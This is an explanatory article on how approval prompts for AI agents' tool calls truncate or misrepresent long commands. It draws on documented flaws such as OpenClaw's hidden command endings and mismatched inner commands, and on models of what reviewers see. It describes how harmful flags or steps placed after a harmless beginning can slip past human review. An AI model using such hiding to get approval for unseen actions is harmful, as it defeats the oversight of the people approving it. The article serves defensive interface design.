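# Truncated displays in the review of AI-generated actions

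## What a reviewer sees before an AI system acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer, edit files or send messages. Each action it requests is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. Because a mistaken or manipulated call can destroy data or send it to strangers, many products hold some calls until a reviewer allows them. The reviewer is normally the person using the agent, but it can also be an automated reviewer, either a classifier or a second language model. Interfaces often truncate long calls to fit a limit on length or space, so the reviewer decides whether to allow a whole action after reading only part of it.

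### From proposal to run

When a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check that a project still works, the agent might propose to run `npm test`, the usual command for starting a JavaScript project's tests. At this point the proposal is structured data consisting of a tool name, `Bash` (a program that executes typed commands), and an input that contains the command. The agent can read and search files without asking, but Anthropic lists shell commands and file edits among the actions that need approval, so the run stops and an approval prompt appears. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation has the title "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite", the command and four possible answers. Two are a plain yes and a plain no. The other two also change what happens later, either by ending the questions about commands that start with `npm test` or by switching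 the session to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions. If the programmer picks the plain yes, the tool receives the stored input and the tests run.

Developers who build their own interface on Anthropic's toolkit have to write the code that shows the reviewer a proposed action and collects an answer. As Anthropic describes it, the agent sends the developer's application the tool name and input, then pauses until the application returns "allow" or "deny". After an "allow", the tool runs with the input the agent requested, unless the application returns a modified input. The application doesn't send back the text it displayed, so nothing in the exchange compares what the reviewer read with what the tool is about to do.

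The stored action and the displayed text are separate objects, and they can differ without anyone intending it. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, a sample program gives an agent the request "Cancel order 123." The cancelling tool takes an order number as its argument, as another version of the sample shows, but the approval message contains only "Approval required:" and the name `cancel_order`. A reviewer would learn that the agent wants to cancel an order, but not which one. The sample then approves the call without asking anyone, so it demonstrates the pause and is hardly a recommended review screen. Another OpenAI sample, for weather lookups, includes both the tool name and the arguments in its approval question, so a reviewer would also see the city.

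The name a reviewer sees on screen may differ from the stored name. For example, Claude Code displays one of its tools as "Stop Task" but stores the name as `TaskStop`, so a permission rule that uses the displayed name matches nothing.

Several designs try to ensure that the action executed is exactly the action approved, a guarantee known as binding. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for business software, saves the complete call as a snapshot, sends out an approval request, and resumes from the snapshot after approval so that no parameter can change. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent, stores the pending tool name and arguments with a rationale and sends the user a separate request. The toolkit in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide pauses a run and later resumes it from the same saved state. These designs protect the call between approval and execution, but they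 don't ensure that the reviewer sees all of it, so a call can run exactly as stored after a reviewer has read only half of it.

### Prompts, diffs and session records

Reviewers read approval prompts, diffs and session records. An approval prompt concerns a pending action. A diff shows a proposed change with the added and removed lines marked. It can appear in an approval prompt before the agent edits a file, or later in a pull request, which is a set of code changes that somebody has to accept before they join the main code. A session record is the log of an agent's messages, tool calls and results over a run. People may read it while the agent works or after it has finished, and automated reviewers can read it too.

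*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) provides the best available count of agent systems that use approval prompts. Of the 21 production systems it examined as of April 2026, 15 (71%) used approval at runtime, 16 limited what an agent can reach, and 14 had written policies. The researchers worked from public documents such as manuals, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they may have missed safeguards that companies have not disclosed. The 71% is a share of products and does not measure how often users see a prompt, which can depend heavily on the settings. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox (a confined environment for running commands) cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

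Most of the 15 systems request approval for one command or call at a time. Claude Code does this for shell commands, the agent Manus for terminal commands, and ChatGPT's Actions feature for calls to outside services. Devin, a software-engineering agent, instead submits a plan for approval and later a pull request. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI request permission to go beyond a preset boundary.

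The prompt's contents vary at least as much. ChatGPT Actions and Manus, in its default mode, show little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code shows the raw command, and Gemini CLI adds an explanation of the risk when the agent wants wider permissions. GitHub Copilot's agent mode shows a summary and keeps the detail collapsed until the reviewer opens it. Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays are diffs and plans, which accompany file edits and plan approvals. The typical production prompt is a raw command on a single line. This format suits shell commands poorly, because a command can be almost any length and its last few characters can change what it does.

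Their broader claim that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe needs some care. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic now documents it, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, although Claude Code still asks the user when a rule requires it. Someone therefore has to choose how much of each action to include in an automated reviewer's input, as well as how much to show a person.

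### Material information

Hiding part of an action from a reviewer is a problem only when the hidden part is material. If a prompt for a new file hides the fortieth line of comments, the reviewer has probably lost nothing. US law defines "material" in two settings where one party makes a decision based on text that another party wrote.

The test in securities law comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 TSC and another company, National Industries, sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement, the document that informs shareholders before a vote, recommending the sale of all TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued over facts that the statement omitted. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this too loose and required a substantial likelihood that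 a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact would have to carry real weight in the deliberation or, as the court also put it, significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it would not have to change the vote.

In TSC Industries v. Northway, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a standard that would have treated a fact as material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Court feared that managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Much the same objection applies to an approval screen that displays every byte of every call.

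The "total mix" also mattered in the case itself. The proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it prominently displayed National's 34% stake and the fact that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. Given those disclosures, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hold without a trial that the omission was material. It added that the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law if it had also left out the stake and the nominees. Whether an omission matters depends on what stays visible. If a prompt already shows that a command will erase an entire project folder, the names of the files inside add little.

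The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising and has rules on where disclosures go, ties materiality more closely to the final choice. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), information is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. If consumers would probably have chosen differently with the omitted information, the omission is material and injury is likely. The agency presumes materiality in some cases, such as when the seller knew or should have known that an ordinary buyer would need the omitted fact, and it gives particular weight to health and safety. It accepts that omitting useful information can be innocent. It also judges an advertisement by its intended audience, so one aimed at doctors has to satisfy the standard of a reasonable doctor. Both tests have lasted. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court,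 applied the *TSC* test in a 2019 decision, and the FTC restated its own in the Federal Register (2016).

A fact about an agent's action is material if it would be likely to change the reviewer's decision. This definition is closer to the FTC's than to the Supreme Court's, which also covers facts that bear on a decision without changing it. The legal analogy is limited because courts and regulators judge an omission afterwards, with evidence about what people understood. A designer has to determine what the interface will show for every call before the reviewer decides, without knowing what the reviewer has in mind. The FTC's presumptions are therefore perhaps the most useful part of the analogy for a designer, because they identify kinds of fact to treat as material unless there is a reason not to.

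Suppose an agent has drafted an email to eleven recipients with quarterly sales figures, and the prompt shows three addresses followed by "and 8 more". The reviewer sees the same screen whether all eleven people work in the same department or the last address belongs to a supplier. In the first case the reviewer has missed nothing important, but in the second they have missed the only fact that would have led them to stop the email.

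A short flag can change what a command does. `find`, a standard program for listing files, counts as read-only in Claude Code and normally runs without a prompt. With the flag `-delete`, it erases the files it finds, and Claude Code's manual mode requires approval first. In `find build -type f -delete`, the flag is the last seven characters, and a display that cut them off would make the command look like a harmless listing. A programmer who had asked the agent to clear out old build files would approve the command whether or not the flag was visible, but one who had asked how many files there were would approve it only if the flag was hidden. The interface cannot distinguish these cases, so deletion is a good candidate for something it should presume matters to the reviewer.

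A code change of 400 lines might consist almost entirely of renaming a variable, except for one line that alters an access rule so that anyone with an account can open customer records previously restricted to administrators. That line is 0.25% of the text but contains nearly everything the reviewer needs to know. Showing it may still not be enough. Wang and colleagues note that technical users can judge raw commands but other users typically cannot, and the same problem applies to an access rule written in code. Under the FTC's audience standard, a line does not convey the material fact if its reader cannot interpret it.

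### Truncation and its neighbours

When an interface truncates an action, the visible text is accurate but incomplete. In the email prompt, the reviewer can at least see from "and 8 more" that there are further recipients. Without those words, the truncation would be silent, and the reviewer would have no reason to look for the rest.

A display can also show the wrong thing. MITRE's *CWE-451*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes the case of a JavaScript application that asked users for permission to open a file. The application removed ANSI escape sequences (control codes that terminals use for colours and cursor movements) from the displayed filename but not from the stored one. Users could therefore grant access to a different file from the one named on screen, even if the window was large enough to show the full name.

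A summary can also be true but leave out part of what an action does. "Run the test suite" is a fair summary of `npm test` in most projects, but the command runs whatever script the project has defined under that name. If the script also uploads a report to an outside service, the reviewer sees a true description and the full command but no mention of the upload. Expanding the text would not reveal the upload, because the text never included it. To catch it, somebody has to compare the summary with what the action does. Fixing truncation, by contrast, means showing the missing part or at least marking the cut, and fixing a wrong display means repairing the code that turns the stored action into text.

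CWE-451, "User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information", is broad enough to cover all of these. It applies to interfaces that do not properly represent critical information, which can allow the information or its source to be obscured or spoofed. The entry dates from 2006, and many of its examples come from web browsers and chat programs. In one, a file dialog showed only the beginning of long filenames, which hid a dangerous extension at the end. MITRE lists "visual truncation" and "incorrect indicator" as forms of the weakness, but it has no separate form for an incomplete summary, which has to fall under the general definition or the parent class "Information Loss or Omission". MITRE acknowledges in its notes that the entry needs to be broken down into more precise ones. The label is therefore useful for finding related flaws but not for choosing a repair.

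As MITRE uses the term, visual truncation includes text cut at a fixed length, blank space that pushes the important part out of view, and a stray end-of-input marker that makes a program stop displaying text too early. The simplest form, the fixed-length cut, has already affected AI agents. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists a flaw in the agent program OpenClaw that could hide the ends of oversized commands from the people approving them.

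## How interfaces shorten long content and what is lost

A program can fit a long action into a small space in several ways. Some remove part of the text from the display, while others let the reviewer scroll or click to see the rest. With some methods, the reviewer can't tell that there is more to read, which makes the truncation silent.

| Technique | What goes in and what comes out | Can the reviewer tell that something is missing? | What it costs to see the rest |
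|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on characters | Text of any length goes in; the first 80 characters, say, come out | Only if the program adds a mark | A visit to another screen or file, if one holds the full text |
| Ellipsis | A line too wide for its box goes in; the part that fits comes out, followed by "…" | Yes, but not how much | A hover or a click, if the designer has provided for one |
| Limit on lines | A 40-line command goes in; the first three lines come out | Only if there is a mark; a count such as "37 more lines" also gives the amount | Usually one click or key |
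| Scrolling box | All the text goes in; one window of it is visible at a time | If the scroll bar is visible or the edge cuts through a line | Scrolling, which is slow if it runs sideways |
| Collapsed panel | All the text goes in; a title or summary comes out | If the control is easy to recognise | One click for each panel |
| Pages | All the text goes in; one page comes out at a time | If there is a label such as "page 1 of 4" | One key for each page, and remembering the earlier ones |
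| Content loaded on request | The program fetches or draws only the part in use | If the program gives the total | A click and perhaps a wait; a search may miss what is not loaded |
| Characters that do not print | Text with blank or invisible characters goes in; apparently empty space comes out | Usually not | A view that replaces them with visible symbols |

### Cuts by length, width and line

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. In *Allowlist still visually truncates long commands*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the settings page showed only about the first 25 characters of each entry. One of the user's entries was a 46-character path ending in `pytest`, a program that runs tests. Cutting the path at 25 or even 30 characters leaves only part of the folder path, so an entry for any other program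 in that folder would look the same. A reply in the thread confirmed the bug, added that hovering over an entry did not reveal the rest, and eventually recommended keeping the list in a separate text file. An earlier post, *Allowlist visually truncates long commands*, described the same problem in a version built in August 2025, more than seven months before the build in the later report. Truncation matters more here than in a single prompt, because an entry that users can't read in full keeps permitting commands.

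An interface that caps text length can also warn users when text exceeds the cap. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude Code used to cap the listed descriptions of skills (add-on instructions for the agent) at 250 characters. In April 2026, Anthropic raised the cap to 1,536 characters and added a startup warning if any description exceeds it.

CSS, the language that controls page layout, determines how web pages and desktop programs built with web technology handle text that does not fit. In a draft by the CSS Working Group, a box that hides the end of a wide line adds no mark by default and may cut through a letter. A designer can choose an ellipsis, a custom string or a fade instead. Text that runs over the bottom of a block has a separate setting, which also adds no mark by default. Microsoft notes in its documentation that the setting for wide lines does not affect text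 at the bottom of a box. A designer who has turned on ellipses for long lines could therefore believe that the prompt marks every cut, even though a command with too many lines is still cut off without a mark.

An ellipsis shows a reviewer that text is missing but not how much. CSS-Tricks, a website about web design, warns that readers cannot reveal text hidden behind a CSS ellipsis. But the text is still in the page, so a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, can announce all of it. One reviewer could therefore hear a deletion flag that another cannot see. GitHub's *Truncation*, a guide for designers, calls this difference between users poor practice. Its example of a harmful cut is a newsletter form that stops at "you agree to all…", where a reader cannot tell whether the missing words refer to ordinary terms and conditions or to terms that include a paid trial.

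Approval prompts often limit the number of lines they show, and diff viewers use similar limits. In *agent*, Leal, Mickley-Doyle and colleagues redesigned the approval prompt in the code editor Zed and put the number of lines at the end of a multi-line command. They acknowledged that the count would probably be out of view by default, but did not see this as a reason to hold back the change.

Zed's prompt later showed the first line of a command followed by a count of the remaining lines. In *agent*, a later change to the same editor, Cárdenas, Leal and dino treated this as a security risk because it could hide a dangerous operation. They wrote that terminal commands would now always appear in full, and Zed's release notes described such commands as "fully visible before execution". But when a command has more than three lines, the code in the change shows only three, and the reviewer has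 to click a control giving the number of lines left to see the rest. One of the new tests uses a four-line command whose last line stops running processes, and requires that line to be visible. However, the test checks the text supplied to the prompt and not the prompt as drawn, so it can pass while the fourth line is still behind a control labelled "1 more line".

The effect of a line limit also depends on whether the program counts lines before or after wrapping them to fit the window. *fix(tui): limit user shell output by screen lines* (muyuanjin, 2025) made OpenAI's Codex count the lines of a command's output after wrapping, because a few extremely long lines could otherwise fill the screen. If a program counts before wrapping, a 3,000-character command without line breaks counts as one line and stays within any limit, although it fills 38 lines of an 80-column window.

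Some interfaces cut a command according to its structure rather than its length. In a shell, `&&` joins two commands so that the second runs only if the first succeeds. In *Approval only showing start of command*, a user of Codex reported that the approval prompt showed only the part before `&&`, with no sign of the second step. The user tested this with a harmless second step, approved the command, and found from the output that both steps had run. Expanding the record of the command afterwards did not reveal the second step either. The user also posted a reply from an AI support agent that called this a known limitation, which is weaker evidence than confirmation from OpenAI's staff. In April 2026, Anthropic fixed a related fault in Claude Code that affected multi-line commands beginning with a comment, which is a note that the computer ignores. The session transcript now shows these commands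 in full.

### Text that stays within reach

A scrolling box lets the reviewer read the full text without leaving the decision screen, but the visible part can be mistaken for the whole. *Scrolling and the illusion of completeness* (Oldfield, 2020) describes this illusion as a first screen that seems finished although more information exists below. A command box can produce this effect if its lower edge falls between two lines and the scroll bar is hidden. Some of Claude Code's list panels, for example, show the scroll bar only while the pointer is over the list, according to Anthropic's documentation.

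Sideways scrolling is worse for commands. To read a 3,000-character line through an 80-column window, a reviewer has to scroll about 37 times, and each move takes the earlier text out of view. Under the CSS draft, the browser marks text hidden off the left side only if the designer asked for a mark at both ends. GitHub recommends wrapping long text over truncating it or relying on sideways scrolling, and tells designers to consider whether truncation creates a security risk.

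A collapsed panel is useful only if the reviewer realises it can be opened. GitHub's guide distinguishes text that appears when a user hovers over or focuses on an item from text that appears after a deliberate action such as a click. It advises against relying on hovering, because people who use only a keyboard may never see the text. More people can open a panel by clicking, but they have to choose to do so, and a reviewer who already believes the AI's action is harmless has little reason to.

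A reviewer moving between pages may have to remember a storage location from page one to understand a flag on page four. Liferay's *Do people scroll*, a summary of web research, reports that people read long pages faster than text divided into pages or segments. The finding is limited to web pages and doesn't cover accuracy, but it gives designers a reason to prefer one continuous display when reviewers have to read the whole action.

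Loading content on request saves memory and drawing time. In fullscreen mode, Claude Code keeps only the visible messages in the display, and the terminal's own search cannot find text in the conversation. A user who wants to search everything can press Ctrl+O and then `[`, which writes out the full conversation with all tool output expanded. Anthropic notes that long sessions may pause while this happens. In Gemini CLI, pressing Ctrl+S turns off truncation for long responses, and the user then scrolls back through the terminal. Both methods take little effort, but users have to know the key and suspect that they need it.

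Spaces, line breaks and some special characters are invisible on screen but can weaken any of these displays. A character cap may count them, and enough line breaks will push the next readable text out of a box. The reviewer may then not scroll, even if the scroll bar works, because the text appears to have ended.

### A 3,000-character command in a 12-line window

Suppose an agent proposes a 3,000-character command that copies backups from one cloud storage area to another. Most of the text lists files to skip, but a flag at about character 2,950 deletes every file in the destination that is missing from the source. The approval prompt shows 12 lines of 80 columns, or at most 960 characters. Wrapped to that width, the command takes up 38 lines, and the flag is on line 37.

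The window shows a share *v* of the text, which is 960 divided by 3,000, or 0.32. Assume for the moment that the command contains one material item and that it is equally likely to be anywhere. Let *e* be the probability that the reviewer expands the display, and assume that expanding it shows everything. With probability *e* the item is on screen because the reviewer has expanded the text. With probability 1 − *e* the reviewer sees only the window, which contains the item with probability *v*. The chance that the prompt displays the item is therefore

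*e* + (1 − *e*)*v*

If the reviewer expands one prompt in ten, *e* is 0.1 and the result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.32, or about 0.39.

Some decisions depend on several facts at once, such as the destination, the account and the deletion flag. If there are *k* material items in independent positions and the reviewer must see all of them, the unexpanded window has to contain every one. The chance becomes

*e* + (1 − *e*)*v*ᵏ

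For three items, *v*³ is only about 0.03, and the chance falls to about 0.13. Doubling the window to 24 lines would raise it to 0.34. Persuading reviewers to expand half of all prompts, without changing the window, would raise it to 0.52. When a decision depends on several scattered facts, how often reviewers expand prompts matters more than a moderately larger window.

These numbers are illustrative and do not measure anyone's behaviour. *e* is an assumption and would vary in practice with what the reviewer has already seen. *v* is a maximum because it assumes every line is full. If line breaks in the command left the lines half empty on average, the window would hold 480 characters, *v* would be 0.16, and the chance of seeing a single item would drop to 0.24. The formula for several items underestimates the chance of seeing them all if they are close together. Three adjacent flags are usually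 all visible or all hidden, so the chance of seeing the group is close to the chance of seeing one.

People can also fail to notice text that is displayed. Most of the available figures on where people look come from web pages. UXmatters' *Debunking the Myth of the Fold* (2020) reports an eye-tracking study by the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, in which 120 people spent more than 42% of their viewing time on the top 20% of a page, whatever its length. In another study by the consultancy, cited in McGill University's *Content positioning*, people viewed the strip just above the bottom edge of the first screen 102% more than the strip just below it.

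UXmatters also cites the analytics company Chartbeat, which found that people who scroll spend most of their time below the first screen. The findings are compatible if many visitors never scroll and those who do are interested in the rest. If the same were true of approval prompts, the decision to expand would be especially important, but a reviewer who has to allow or refuse an action has a different task from someone browsing a website. The formula gives the chance that an item is available to notice, which is an upper limit on the chance that the reviewer notices it.

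### Why the end of a command matters

When a display shows only the beginning of the content, assuming that a material item could be anywhere often overstates the chance that the display shows it. In the example, the flag is at character 2,950, so the 12-line window never contains it. The chance that the prompt displays it is therefore *e*, or 0.1, not 0.39.

Several conventions put important parts late. Commands commonly name the program first and add flags afterwards, as in the earlier `find` example, which ended with `-delete`. A redirection, which sends a command's output to a file and can overwrite what was there, usually follows the command that produces the output. The earlier email prompt likewise hid the recipients at the end of the list. A chain of commands often starts with preparation, such as moving to a folder or switching on a programming environment, before the step with lasting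 effects. In the Codex report, the visible part was this kind of preparation. The order can also be deliberate. OSV's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026), a record of the OpenClaw flaw mentioned earlier, concerns harmful text placed after a harmless beginning.

Several of the commands that Cárdenas and colleagues used to test Zed's prompt had the dangerous part on the first line. One begins with a deletion, and another begins by requesting administrator rights. A display that showed only the end of these commands would hide the dangerous part.

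Showing both ends is an easy improvement. Suppose the 12-line window contains the first five lines of the example, a one-line marker stating how much is missing, and the last six lines. This shows 840 characters, or 28% of the text, because the final line of the command is half empty. If the material item could be anywhere, the chance of displaying it would fall slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, because the marker takes up a line. But the deletion flag would now always be on screen.

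If half of all material items are in the last 440 characters and the other half could be anywhere, a display of the beginning alone has a 0.24 chance of including a given item, while a display of both ends has a 0.68 chance. The half-and-half split is invented, but showing both ends does better even if only a small share of material items cluster at the end.

Showing only the beginning and end of a command can still hide an important step. A three-step command can begin and end harmlessly while its second step changes who has access to a database. The interface has to mark the gap clearly, or the reviewer may read the two ends as one continuous command with a different meaning. The reviewer also needs a way to read the hidden part. In *Bug in /btw popup overlay (CLI version)*, a user of Google's Antigravity CLI described a popup in which the Tab key seemed to jump between the beginning and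 end of a long answer, with no apparent way to read the middle. That popup showed an answer, not an approval request, but the same behaviour in an approval prompt would prevent the reviewer from checking the whole action.

### The case for shortening

Showing the full text also causes problems. On a phone that fits 40 characters on a line, the example command would need 75 lines. *UI Issue*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, reports that an approval popup for agent commands grew with the number of options until the Submit button could become difficult or impossible to click. OpenAI's Codex also had trouble with large commands, so Rose (2025), in *tui*, moved the command from the approval dialog to the session history, under the heading "Proposed Command", and left only the reason and the instructions in the dialog. The dialog now stays small whatever the command's length, but reviewers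 may have to look back through the history to read the command they are approving. After the decision, Codex keeps a one-line record cut to 80 characters.

Much long text is repetitive or hard for a person to use. In April 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that when the agent writes a file as one very long line, the interface truncates the line instead of spreading it over many screens. The company's example was minified JSON, data with the spaces and line breaks removed to save room. Few reviewers could check such a line by eye. The prompt can also add repetition. Codex offered an option to permit future commands with the same beginning, and it printed that beginning in the option's label. Labels that ran over several lines were hard to read, so the change titled *fix* removed the option in those cases. The reviewer lost a shortcut but no information about the pending command.

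In the cloud example, the list of files to skip is the obvious part to shorten. Cutting the text after 960 characters instead fills the window with that list and hides the deletion flag. A better layout could collapse the list and show the deletion on its own line.

Reading a long command takes time even when the display is good. The example command is as long as 500 words of prose, at six characters a word including the space. Nielsen's *How Little Do Users Read?*, an older article on web use, assumed that highly literate people read 250 words a minute. At that speed, the full command takes two minutes to read and the 12-line window about 38 seconds. Ten such commands would take twenty minutes to read in full, and probably longer if they are dense with flags and file paths, which are probably slower to read than prose.

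People may not spend that time. Nielsen found that visitors stayed only 4.4 seconds longer for each additional 100 words on a web page, enough to read about 18% of the added text. At the same rate, a reviewer shown the other 340 words of the command would spend 15 more seconds on text that needs 82. Nielsen's study did not track eye movements, so it cannot show which words people read, and someone approving a deletion may take more care than someone browsing. Still, the result suggests that many reviewers would skim a full display. A reviewer who skims might miss the flag on line 37, but one who knows to look for deletions could find it in a few seconds. That is not possible with the 12-line window, which does not show line 37.

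## Approval prompts for commands and tool calls

Before version 2026.5.18, OpenClaw could hide the end of a long command, much like the 12-line window. The approval prompt showed a shortened command, but OpenClaw ran the full text after approval. NIST received the record of this flaw, CVE-2026-53829, in June 2026. The flaw is the clearest documented case of truncation in an approval prompt because the project's advisory lists the affected installations and explains what their users should do.

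### A long command in OpenClaw

*OpenClaw*, a copy of the advisory from the security company Corgea, gives two conditions for the flaw. The installation had to require approval for commands, and a logged-in caller had to be able to request a command long enough for the approval view to shorten it. The flaw gave no access to anyone without a login. The advisory does not give the length at which the view began to shorten commands.

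An attack needed one party to request the command and another to approve it. These can be different people in OpenClaw, because it can send approval prompts to chat services such as Slack, Discord and Telegram, and requesters do not have to be approvers, according to its documentation from May 2026. A whole Telegram group may see a prompt that only a few listed members can answer. This lets many people on a team use the agent while a few decide what runs on the machine. The shortened prompt weakened this control because someone who could only make requests could get approval for steps the approver had never seen.

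Both published severity scores fall in the "high" band. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard formula for rating software flaws, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.18* rates it 8.5 under version 4.0. Both scores are lower because the attack needs the approver to click. If the attack did not need that click, the version 3.1 score would be 8.8. The reduction makes sense if the approver might well refuse, but one who saw only a harmless beginning had little reason to.

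The two databases also classify the flaw differently. VulnCheck uses CWE-451, the category for misleading interfaces, while GitLab uses categories for faulty access control and authorisation. Both classifications are reasonable. Missing text is a display fault, but because a click on an approval screen grants permission, it can also lead users to authorise something they didn't mean to allow.

Users who had not yet upgraded were advised to avoid approving unusually long commands and to let only trusted operators approve. The first part is hard to follow when the display has already shortened the command. A cautious reviewer could refuse any command that seemed to fill the available space, but would also refuse some harmless ones. Limiting approval to trusted operators is of limited help because they see the same shortened text as anyone else.

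The advisory names the fixed version but does not explain how the fix works. Some secondary accounts say that OpenClaw now refuses oversized commands, but this is unconfirmed. Neither the advisory nor the project's documentation on advanced approval settings and the command for managing approvals mentions such a refusal.

OpenClaw's October 2026 instructions do describe a fuller display, in which a reviewer can list pending requests in a terminal. The list begins with a compact table showing each request's shortened command or summary, the agent and session responsible, the request's age and the time left to answer it. Below the table, OpenClaw always prints the full text of every request, so that a narrow terminal cannot hide the end of a command. It replaces unsafe control characters with visible codes, which deals with the invisible text described earlier. The reviewer then answers by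 copying the request's full identifier. OpenClaw rejects any identifier that could refer to two requests.

These instructions apply to the terminal. For chat services, the May documentation says that prompts sent to the chat where a request began will include the command text, but it does not specify what happens to a very long command. According to the release notes for version 2026.5.19, OpenClaw now cuts ordinary prose in chat progress messages at the end of a word but preserves the ends of commands and file paths. Progress messages do not ask for permission, but the change reflects the same concern about what the end of a command may contain.

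An older copy of OpenClaw's documentation lists the contents of the confirmation dialog as including "command + args", the working directory (the folder in which the command runs) and the agent's identifier. A tester who checked the faulty prompt against that list could have passed it, because it contained a command and at least some of its arguments. To catch the flaw, the tester would have needed a requirement to show all the arguments and a test command long enough to exceed the limit.

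### A different command from the one on screen

OpenClaw had fixed another approval flaw, CVE-2026-32971, in March 2026. Some commands start one program and give it a second command to run. OpenClaw's approval prompts for commands on a node host (a machine that runs commands on behalf of the main OpenClaw program) could show the inner command without the outer one. OSV's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026) gives an example in which the reviewer would see `jq --version`, a harmless request for a program's version number. The node host would run the outer command containing this text, and the outer program could do something else entirely.

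The visible command in this example is only 12 characters long, so a larger display would not have helped.

This flaw was harder to exploit than the truncation flaw because the attacker had to place or choose a program on the machine and then trigger a command of the right form. OSV's *Node-Host Approval UI Mismatch Allows Execution of Unintended Commands* (2026) has a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.3, against 8.5 for the truncation flaw. The two ratings differ only in the difficulty of the attack. Either attack, if successful, could seriously affect the machine's data and operation.

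Version 2026.3.11 fixed the problem by binding each approval to the exact list of arguments that the machine would execute. OpenClaw kept the inner command as a secondary preview, which is useful because the outer part is often routine and the inner part is easier to read. The preview no longer defines what the reviewer has approved.

### Why an approval needs both a complete display and binding

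The truncation flaw affected every version of OpenClaw before 2026.5.18, including those released after the March fix. Those later versions tied node-host approvals to the exact arguments, but an approval view could still shorten a long command.

The advisory on the truncation flaw describes it as a problem of both "display and binding". If the reviewer approved the text on the screen, binding failed because OpenClaw ran more than they had allowed. Most reviewers would probably say they had approved what they read, but if the approval applied to the stored command, the command ran as approved.

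A little notation separates the two requirements. Let *a* be the stored action, *d*(*a*) the text that the prompt displays for it, and *x* the action that runs. Binding means that

*x* = *a*

A display is complete if two different actions never produce the same text. In other words, for any actions *a* and *b*,

if *d*(*a*) = *d*(*b*), then *a* = *b*

A prompt that shows only the first 960 characters fails this test, because all commands with the same first 960 characters look identical. A prompt that shows only the inner command also fails, because many outer programs could contain the same inner command.

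If the display is complete but there is no binding, *b* can run after the reviewer has read all of *a*. If there is binding but the display is incomplete, *a* will run, but the reviewer cannot tell from the screen whether they are approving *a* or *b*. When both requirements hold, the text on the screen determines what will run.

A display that printed each command as a unique, long string of numbers would meet this definition, but hardly anyone could read it. OpenClaw's full request text is more practical because it encodes only the characters that could mislead. A command full of control characters would look ugly in this form, but that would warn the reviewer that something was unusual.

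The stored action also has to include the circumstances in which a command runs. For example, `rm -r build` deletes the folder called `build` in the working directory, so a reviewer who cannot see the working directory could read the whole command without knowing which folder it would delete. According to OpenClaw's May documentation, approvals for commands that run a program through an interpreter, such as Python, always cover the exact arguments, the working directory and the environment (the settings the command inherits).

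Scripts are harder to handle. The command `python3 cleanup.py` has only 18 characters, but almost everything it does depends on the contents of `cleanup.py`. OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to a snapshot of that file, so that nobody can change the script between the approval and the run. This does not display the script's contents, so the reviewer may still be approving a script they have never read.

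If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one local file behind such a command, it cannot determine what an approval would cover, so it refuses to run the command based on an approval. The May documentation includes package scripts, such as those started by `npm test`, among these cases. This is inconvenient for programmers, who run package scripts all the time. The documentation suggests using a sandbox or a separate machine, or explicitly trusting the program and accepting the wider risk.

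### Tool names without arguments

A prompt that names a tool but omits its arguments is an extreme case of an incomplete display. In the OpenAI sample described earlier, the reviewer sees `cancel_order` but not the order number. If order numbers have six digits, a million different calls produce the same prompt.

Designers have understandable reasons for omitting arguments. A tool's name is short and often reads like plain English, while its arguments may be a block of nested data with dozens of fields, some of them private. The name is enough for some tools. A tool that returns the current time may take no arguments, and few people would refuse a weather lookup because of the city. Other arguments often matter to the decision, such as the recipient of a message, the amount of a payment or the folder that a command will delete. The data that ChatGPT's Actions feature sends to outside services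 often matters too, but its prompts, as noted earlier, show little more than a request to allow the call.

Developers can sometimes move this information into the tool itself. If a tool can send messages only to the user's own team, its name in the prompt can show the reviewer that the message won't go to anyone else. The reviewer may still need to read the message, but a long list of addresses can no longer hide an outsider. The agent becomes less flexible, because it needs a different tool to write to anyone outside the team.

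### Permissions that cover later calls

Many prompts offer to allow similar actions in future, so one decision can cover arguments that have not been written yet. For example, a Claude Code user who is shown one `npm test` command can allow all later commands that begin the same way. Displaying the first command in full does not help the user review the later ones, because no prompt appears for them.

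How much a standing permission covers depends on what the product compares with each new request. In OpenClaw's May documentation, an allowlist entry normally matches a program's location and does not limit its arguments, although the user can add a pattern that the arguments must fit. Leaving arguments unrestricted may be acceptable for a program that does one narrow job, but it is much riskier for Python, because an argument can contain an entire program. For such cases, the documentation recommends a stricter setting that requires separate approval for code written directly into the command.

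By October, OpenClaw had narrowed what a reviewer permits by choosing "allow-always" in a prompt. According to its October documentation, the choice covers only the same arguments in the same working directory. Version 2026.8.1 added the directory condition. Upgrading does not remove rules that users wrote by hand, so an old rule that permits a program with any arguments can still apply alongside the narrower permissions.

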